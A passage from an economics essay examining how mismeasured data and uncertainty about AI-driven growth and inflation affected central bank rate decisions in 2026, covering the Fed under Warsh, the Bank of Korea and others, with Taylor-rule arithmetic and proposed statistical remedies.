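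Overestimating inflation's persistence therefore does almost no harm, because inflation goes away anyway, but underestimating it does a lot. In Tetlow's model, the best policy is to act as if persistence were about 0.94, which means reacting more strongly to inflation than the best guess of persistence would suggest. Policymakers who can't assign probabilities and want to guard against the worst case should act as if it were 1. Tetlow describes the model as essentially a toy, and he finds that uncertainty about many other features of the economy calls for a weaker response or no change.

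*Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024), a larger study of the euro area by three International Monetary Fund economists, reaches a similar conclusion. It examines the European Central Bank's position in early 2023. In the baseline, the bank's policy rate peaks at 3.7%. Insuring against persistent inflation would have raised the rate by as much as 0.6 percentage points. The study also tests a wait-and-see approach, in which the bank assumes low persistence and changes course once it learns otherwise. The bank then has to raise rates much further and faster, which can strain borrowers and financial markets.

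Whether this applies to AI depends on the kind of inflation. A strong response to a one-off jump in memory chip prices would be a mistake. But by 2026 US inflation had been above target for five years and had spread across many categories, so it was reasonable to fear that it would be highly persistent. Guarding against persistent inflation may also sacrifice more output than these models suggest, because if AI is expanding supply, the economy could produce more without adding to inflation.

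The advice to follow the data has a different weakness, which is that more data reduce random errors but not systematic ones. If each quarter's estimate of the output gap is off by a random amount, typically 1 percentage point, the average of four independent estimates is typically off by only 0.5. But if all four assume a natural rate of unemployment that is 2 percentage points too low, averaging does not remove the resulting error. A Fed official who waited for a few more months of core inflation data in the first half of 2026 would have seen figures that included the same ill-fitting software index and the same portfolio fees.

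Waiting for reliable data also takes longer than it seems. The growth figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 was still being revised in the autumn of 2026, and a rate change then takes a year or more to have its full effect. Greenspan also relied on data, but he looked for figures that could contradict the headline ones. He paid more attention to individual industries than to GDP, which was risky because many industries mainly make goods that other industries use up. Still, checking the headline figures against other data is much better than reacting to each release.

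A gradual approach makes the most sense for GDP, where quarterly errors are large and often reverse, and the least when inflation is already high and might persist. The bulletin doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### Rules that do without the benchmarks

Another response is to stop relying on numbers nobody can observe. Orphanides and Williams start from a Taylor rule that uses unemployment instead of the output gap, and allow it to depend partly on last quarter's interest rate. Mistaken benchmarks then cause this error:

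error in policy rate = (1 − k) × error in neutral rate + w × error in natural rate of unemployment

Here k is the weight on last quarter's rate, and w is how far the central bank cuts for each point of unemployment above the natural rate. In the ordinary Taylor rule, k is 0 and w is about 1. If officials put both benchmarks 0.5 points too low, they set the policy rate a full point too low. With k at 1 and w at 0, the error disappears, and what is left is called a difference rule. With invented weights, it might look like this:

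new rate = last quarter's rate + 0.25 × (inflation − 2) − 0.5 × change in unemployment

If the rate is 4%, inflation is 3.2% and unemployment has fallen by 0.1 points, the new rate is 4 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 4.35%. The rule doesn't require an estimate of the neutral rate. It raises the rate as long as inflation is too high, so the rate reaches the right level by trial and error.

The formula also can't get stuck as policy did in the 1970s, because when the interest rate and unemployment both hold steady, it balances only if inflation is at 2%. In simulations by Orphanides and Williams, a rule of this kind would have produced considerably better results in that decade. They also find that the Fed's policy in the 1990s was close to such a rule, and that a central bank does worse if it underestimates the error in its benchmarks than if it overestimates it.

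Two other studies support this. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) tested such rules in four models of the US economy. A version tuned to one model also did well in the other three, while more complicated rules often failed outside the model they were made for. *Monetary Policy with Imperfect Knowledge* (Orphanides and Williams, 2005) assumes that the public, too, is still learning how the economy works, and finds that standard Taylor rules then perform very poorly.

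A difference rule ignores the level of unemployment. If unemployment stops rising at 10%, the rule no longer calls for a cut in response to it, even though the economy is clearly weak. The Taylor rule would do better if officials knew the natural rates well. Difference rules that respond to GDP growth instead of unemployment also require an estimate of the sustainable growth rate, which AI may be changing. Orphanides later tested a simple growth-based rule on the data and forecasts available to the Fed since the early 1990s. He found that policy had stayed close to the rule, except around what he calls the Fed's post-pandemic policy error.

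A difference rule has another drawback in the AI boom. Wrong benchmarks don't affect it, but it is more exposed to a wrong inflation figure because it adds the error again every quarter. With the weights above, reading 3.2% inflation as 3.4% raises the rate by an unnecessary 0.05 points a quarter. After six quarters the excess is 0.3 points, as large as under the Taylor rule, and it keeps growing. When statisticians correct the index, the Taylor rule's rate drops by 0.3 points at once. The difference rule stops adding to the error, but its rate stays too high until inflation falls below target or officials go back and recalculate.

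## What central banks made of the data in 2026

Between July and early December 2026, the Fed raised its interest rate once and the Bank of Korea raised its own three times. Showing that an AI-related misreading changed one of these decisions would require a figure that officials got wrong or misunderstood, evidence that they relied on it, and a reason to think the correct reading would have led to a different rate. No decision covered here meets all three conditions, though a few are worth examining closely.

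Hernández de Cos said in his September speech in Mumbai that AI doesn't change central banks' mandates but makes economies harder to interpret, because it affects demand, supply and financial markets at once (Reuters, *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says*). He also called much of the lending behind the boom "opaque and interconnected", which makes it hard for central banks to see who would bear the losses in a bust.

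When a central bank has a fixed inflation target, a small measurement error matters less the further inflation is from that target. US core inflation was at least one percentage point above the Fed's 2% target in every month from May to October, while the best-documented measurement error in it was about 0.2 points. Officials could misjudge AI's effect on the figure and still be right that inflation was too high. The same error would matter much more to a central bank with inflation at 2.1%.

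### Warsh's case for lower rates

Kevin Warsh, who took over the Fed in the spring of 2026, had argued that AI would make the economy more efficient, so that growth could speed up without adding to inflation, which could allow the Fed to lower interest rates. In terms of the Taylor rule, he expected potential output to grow faster than spending and open a negative output gap.

This argument works only if the productivity gains arrive soon and the neutral rate doesn't rise enough to cancel them. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, questioned both conditions in November. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, quotes him as saying that permanently faster productivity growth could make firms want to invest more, which would raise interest rates over time even if inflation fell. A few days later, Jefferson said that the AI buildout was already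 increasing demand and inflation, and that productivity gains would ease prices only "in the future", without giving a date (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

Warsh still expects large gains from AI. In October he said it could significantly raise productivity over the medium term, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Chair Warsh Says AI Could Boost US Economic Productivity* (2026). On 16 November he told a Fed conference in San Francisco that AI could speed up the generation of ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. But Rugaber notes that Warsh spent more time than in earlier speeches on the dangers, including widespread job losses and a fall in share prices that slows the economy. He didn't mention inflation, although figures published six days earlier had shown it accelerating and many of his colleagues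 blamed data centres for part of it.

Warsh's votes are better evidence of his position than his speeches. Although he is optimistic about AI, he has not voted for a cut as chair. He voted to hold rates in July and to raise them in September, and said in October that "inflation is too high".

### The Fed's decisions from July to October

The committee was already divided at Warsh's first meeting, in June. Some officials saw the AI buildout continuing to push up prices, while others were more confident that falling energy prices would reduce inflation (Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026)). Most thought that growth above potential, partly due to AI investment, could make inflation more persistent, according to Newsquawk's *FOMC minutes participants generally saw upside risks to price stability as elevated* (2026). AP's *Fed minutes* reports that "many"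 of the 19 officials expected the policy rate to end the year unchanged or slightly lower, and "many" expected it to end higher.

| Meeting ending | Target range | Vote | Who disagreed | Core PCE inflation known or estimated at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Held at 3.5–3.75% | 9–3 | Hammack, Kashkari and Logan wanted a rise | 3.3% for June (staff estimate) |
| 16 September | Raised to 3.75–4% | Unanimous | Nobody | 3.4% for August (staff estimate), or 3.2% with BEA's coming methods |
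| 28 October | Held at 3.75–4% | 10–2 | Cook and Hammack wanted a rise | 3.0% for August (published) |

In July several Federal Reserve officials thought AI had so far affected only a few consumer prices. Several others thought AI investment was already pushing up prices more widely, or soon would, by raising total demand. A few thought it was too early to tell. The minutes don't attribute these views to named officials, so outsiders can't match them with votes. The officials who wanted a rate rise argued that price pressures were broad, and a few of them thought acting early could avoid a steeper series of increases later. The majority preferred to wait for more data on inflation, which had just fallen along with energy prices.

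The September rate increase was the first in three years (Mueller, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*, 2026). Warsh justified it by citing a strengthening economy, inflation above target and geopolitical "hot spots", according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026). He didn't list AI as a reason, though AI investment was one source of the economy's strength.

He also said the committee was removing "a dose of accommodation", whereas policy had earlier been described as "modestly restrictive". The target range had been 3.5–3.75% all summer, so officials had evidently changed their minds about how that rate was affecting the economy. Heavy AI investment would be a good reason to think the neutral rate had risen, but persistent inflation alone could explain the change, because it lowers the real policy rate. Warsh's three reasons don't show which explanation is right.

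In October, a governor and a regional Fed president dissented together for the first time since 1992 (Gioino 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). The majority again wanted more information. *'Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers'* (Lichtenberg 2026) quotes minutes showing that almost all officials nevertheless thought further rate increases would probably be appropriate. Many said that demand from the AI buildout was straining supply and raising the prices of consumer technology, and several saw price pressures spreading beyond the industries data centres directly affect.

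The Fed's staff had already named the AI buildout as a cause of inflation in the summer, before Lichtenberg presented AI as a new suspected cause. More officials came to share this view after July, when "some" noted price pressures on phones, computers, software and electricity.

Outside economists drew opposite conclusions from the same data. Bank of America's analysts thought the Fed was falling behind on inflation. Paul Donovan of UBS Global Wealth Management thought the Fed had little influence over AI-related demand, and that offsetting it would require "near-recessionary conditions" for borrowers who respond to interest rates. Fed governor Christopher Waller leaned towards a quarter-point increase at the meeting of 8–9 December and said the committee should consider half a point if inflation was high. In mid-November traders put the odds of a quarter-point rise at about 96%.

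### Did the data mislead the Fed?

The measured rise in software prices and portfolio fees is the most likely case of distorted data affecting a rate decision. It inflated core inflation until the Bureau of Economic Analysis changed its methods on 30 September. But Federal Reserve officials knew about the problem before they raised rates. According to the Fed's September minutes, staff estimated core inflation for August at 3.4% with the existing methods and 3.2% with the new ones.

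That gap changes the Taylor rule's rate by slightly more than the increase the committee approved. This doesn't show that the error caused the increase, because the committee wasn't following the rule. Even with the lower figure, the rule gave a rate almost a full point above the top of the new range.

Two weeks after the vote, BEA put core inflation for August at 3.0%, lower than either staff estimate. The same update raised growth in the first half of the year from an annual rate of 1.8% to 2.4%, a revision that Warsh mentioned in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). The two surprises partly cancel:

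| Surprise in the September update | Effect on the Taylor rule's rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Core inflation at 3.0% instead of 3.2% | −0.3 |
| Output 0.3% higher by mid-year, with potential output unchanged | +0.15 |
| Total | −0.15 |

If annualized growth is 0.6 percentage points higher for half a year, output ends up 0.3% higher. Had officials seen these figures, one or two might have preferred to wait, but the vote was unanimous, so their dissent probably wouldn't have changed the decision.

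The revision is harder to rule out as an influence on the October hold. Officials had the lower inflation figure by then, and investors had reduced the odds of an October increase on the morning BEA published it. If some of the majority chose to wait because of it, the correction of an error changed the decision, or at least its timing. Warsh mentioned the revision to growth in his opening statement but not the one to inflation, so this remains a guess.

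Before September the faulty index overstated inflation, which should have pushed the Fed towards raising rates, but it held them steady. The error might have had more influence on the three dissenters in July. But they based their case on the breadth of price increases, and core inflation of 3.1% instead of 3.3% would hardly have weakened that case.

The Fed could also have misread domestic demand. In July and September its staff highlighted final sales to private domestic purchasers, which were growing faster than GDP but count imported servers in full. But in their September review they also noted that the AI buildout was increasing imports of high-tech equipment, so the committee had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. Unemployment fell to 4.1% in July and August, and BEA later raised its estimates of GDP growth, so the economy was in fact fairly strong.

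Wage growth gave officials less reason to raise rates. Average hourly earnings rose 3.1% over the year to August, less than total PCE inflation on either method. In October most officials judged wage growth broadly consistent with the 2% inflation target. Labour market data, which do not depend on the faulty price indexes, showed little sign of overheating.

In October, the Fed's rate-setting committee said that "Productivity growth is strong" (Dow Jones' *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026)). Nobody can yet say whether the Fed has misjudged productivity. Economists could need years of data to tell whether growth will stay strong, and so whether rates were too low or too high.

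If data centre construction slowed, central banks could make a new mistake by overestimating the damage to growth. In the November elections, voters in 44 places approved restrictions on data centres, and David Rosenberg of Rosenberg Research asked how much the resulting damage to growth would influence the Fed. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimates that AI investment accounted for about 65% of US growth over three quarters, though he says the share would be smaller after subtracting imports. If construction stopped, imports of servers would fall too, so an official who took the 65% literally might cut rates too far.

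### The Fed's task forces

Warsh set up five task forces soon after he became Fed chair. One covers AI's effects on productivity and jobs, and others cover inflation measurement and the economic data the Fed uses. Their recommendations are due by the end of the year, according to Axios.

The AI group's leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic (Rugaber (2026), in *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations*). All three know the technology well, but they also have ties to companies that sell or finance it. Those ties are a drawback because the group is studying how much AI will raise productivity, and its estimates can't be checked against results for years. The leaders of the data group include the Harvard economist Raj Chetty, who has used very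 large data sets to follow families' incomes over decades. Similar records could help answer questions that the national accounts can't, such as how much shareholders spend out of their gains.

In late November the AI group had still not settled who would gain from AI or how widely jobs would change, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026). Warsh had asked it whether the benefits would go to workers, to consumers through lower prices, or to the owners of capital. A shift of income towards owners would tend to lower the neutral interest rate. Because the group was still considering these questions, its conclusions can't have shaped the decisions from July to October.

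### Korea and its neighbours

The Bank of Korea had some of the most misleading data of 2026. In the third quarter, income was growing far faster than output while household consumption was falling, so the Bank could have justified a wide range of interest rates depending on which series it used.

The Bank of Korea raised its rate from 2.5% to 3% in two quarter-point increases in July and August. On 22 October all seven board members voted to hold, and the bank described the pause as the "payoff" from having acted early (Park, 2026, *BOK keeps rate steady at 3%, but further hikes remain on table*). On 26 November it raised the rate to 3.25%. Two of the seven members wanted to hold, but the whole board left room for further increases over the next six months (Dow Jones, 2026, *Bank of Korea Resumes Rate Hikes as AI Boom Fuels Growth*).

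Consumer inflation was falling when the bank made that decision, from 3.1% in August to 2.9% in September and 2.8% in October, but it was still above the 2% target (Lee (2026), in *BOK raises key rate by quarter point to 3.25%*). The outlook for growth changed more. The bank raised its growth forecast for 2026 from 3.3% to 3.9% and its forecast for 2027 from 2.9% to 4.1%, mostly because of chips. The 2027 revision was its largest since it began publishing forecasts for the following year in 2008.

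Together, the two revisions put output in 2027 about 1.8% above the path the bank had expected in August. If potential output were unchanged, that would add 0.9 percentage points to the Taylor rule's rate. But some of the extra output comes from new chip factories, which also raise potential output and put little pressure on the rest of the labour market. A quarter-point rise makes sense if the bank expects only part of the chip boom to turn into demand at home.

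Governor Shin Hyun-song expects chipmakers' earnings to support the wider economy eventually, but acknowledges that households have yet to benefit fully (Lee (2026), in *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*). So the Bank of Korea knew the difference between the country's income and its households' spending. If chip profits never reach households, the November rate increase will have been a forecasting error. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.3% in 2027, according to Korea Pro's *Bank of Korea raises rates as chip boom drives sharp upgrade* (2026), compared with the bank's forecast of 4.1%. That difference of 0.8 percentage points changes the rule's rate by 0.4 percentage points, which is more than the November increase.

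Income and output diverge less in Taiwan, but its output is hard to judge. If its central bank assumed that potential output grows by 3% a year and that the economy had started at its potential, growth of 14.36% would imply an output gap of about 11% and add more than five percentage points to the rate the rule prescribes. Consumer inflation of 2.73% doesn't suggest a gap that large, so much of the growth evidently came from capacity that the 3% assumption leaves out.

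Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, steers the exchange rate instead of setting a policy interest rate. It lets the currency rise faster when it wants to restrain inflation, because a stronger currency makes imports cheaper. If it counted the full value of AI exports as national income, without subtracting their imported content, it could let the currency rise too fast and hurt exporters unrelated to AI.

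### Europe and Australia

The European Central Bank also raised its policy rate before the Fed's September meeting. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, the ECB cited inflationary pressure from the conflict in the Middle East. AI doesn't appear in that explanation, and Lane's view that people adjust their spending only as they learn about AI's benefits implies a small early effect on inflation. Goldman Sachs estimated the error at about 0.1 points for other developed economies, including Europe, or 0.15 points on a Taylor rule. An error of that size could change the result of a close vote but could hardly be the main reason for a rate change.

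In Europe, energy prices make AI's contribution to inflation harder to isolate. If new data centres compete for electricity while gas is scarce, the resulting price rise looks like an energy shock, even though AI demand contributed to it. A central bank that does not respond to the rise because it treats it as an energy shock could then overlook excess demand.

In Australia, officials could misread the figure for investment by the information, media and telecommunications sectors, which exceeds 1% of GDP. If, to use invented figures, this investment rose from 0.7% to 1% of GDP in a year and three-quarters of the increase went on imports, it would add less than 0.1 percentage points to growth. An official who forgot the imports would overestimate output by about 0.2%, which would raise the rule's rate by 0.1 points. An official who mistook the full 1% for a contribution to growth would overestimate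 output by about 0.9% and the rate by almost half a point, enough to change a decision.

### Practical remedies

In September, the Fed's staff used the simplest remedy by showing officials inflation under both the old and new methods. This takes little effort and doesn't require agreement on which method is better, but it works only for errors that somebody has already found and measured. BEA's change of price sources permanently fixes part of the software problem, but the new index for portfolio management has its own weaknesses.

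Another option is to publish series that leave AI out. In July some officials looked at inflation without the items that tariffs and energy affect most, and still found it too high. The same can be done for AI with a short formula:

inflation without an item = (total inflation − weight × item's inflation) / (1 − weight)

Core inflation for the year to May was first published as 3.4%. Software prices rose by 14.5% and had a weight of 1.2%, so they contributed 0.17 percentage points. Without software, core inflation was (3.4 − 0.17) / 0.988, or about 3.3%. Removing software lowers the rate by only about 0.13 points because the remaining items then count for slightly more.

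An inflation series that excludes AI-related goods is a useful check on the standard measure, but replacing that measure with it would be risky. The series removes the price of a laptop but still reflects the higher wages of electricians who build data centres and the electricity costs that hospitals pass on. Officials would also be tempted to exclude whichever prices are rising fastest. Once they have excluded the effects of tariffs, energy and AI, low inflation in the remaining prices is a poor guide to what households pay.

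For GDP and trade, a separate AI account would help more. Statisticians already build satellite accounts for activities spread over many industries, such as tourism. These accounts regroup the data around one subject without changing the main GDP figure. An AI account would bring together investment, imports, exports, inventories and sales of computing services, so that readers could see both the gross and net contributions.

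Parts of this account already exist. Soto and colleagues list investment categories, and Waugh lists product codes for trade, but the two lists don't match and neither identifies the buyer. Statisticians would have to ask data centre operators what they bought, where it was made and when it went into service. They would also need figures from chip designers such as Nvidia for goods that never cross the US border. Even then, they would have to decide how much of a general-purpose item, such as a power station or an office program, counts as AI, so the account should show a range of estimates.

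Warsh has also changed the Fed's calendar. In July he suggested holding six scheduled meetings a year so that officials would have more new information at each one. The Fed will instead keep eight, but one in 2027 will cover only long-term strategy, with no vote on interest rates. Warsh expects two such meetings in 2028, which would leave six to set rates. Officials would then decide about every two months and react less to a single faulty release, but they would also take longer to correct a wrong rate unless they called an extra meeting.

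The strategy meetings could be more useful than the longer gaps. Warsh says Fed staff have begun to work through scenarios for AI's effects. A committee with time to compare them could look for a policy that would do tolerable damage whether the productivity gains come early, late or not at all. It could also decide in advance which figures would lead it to change policy.
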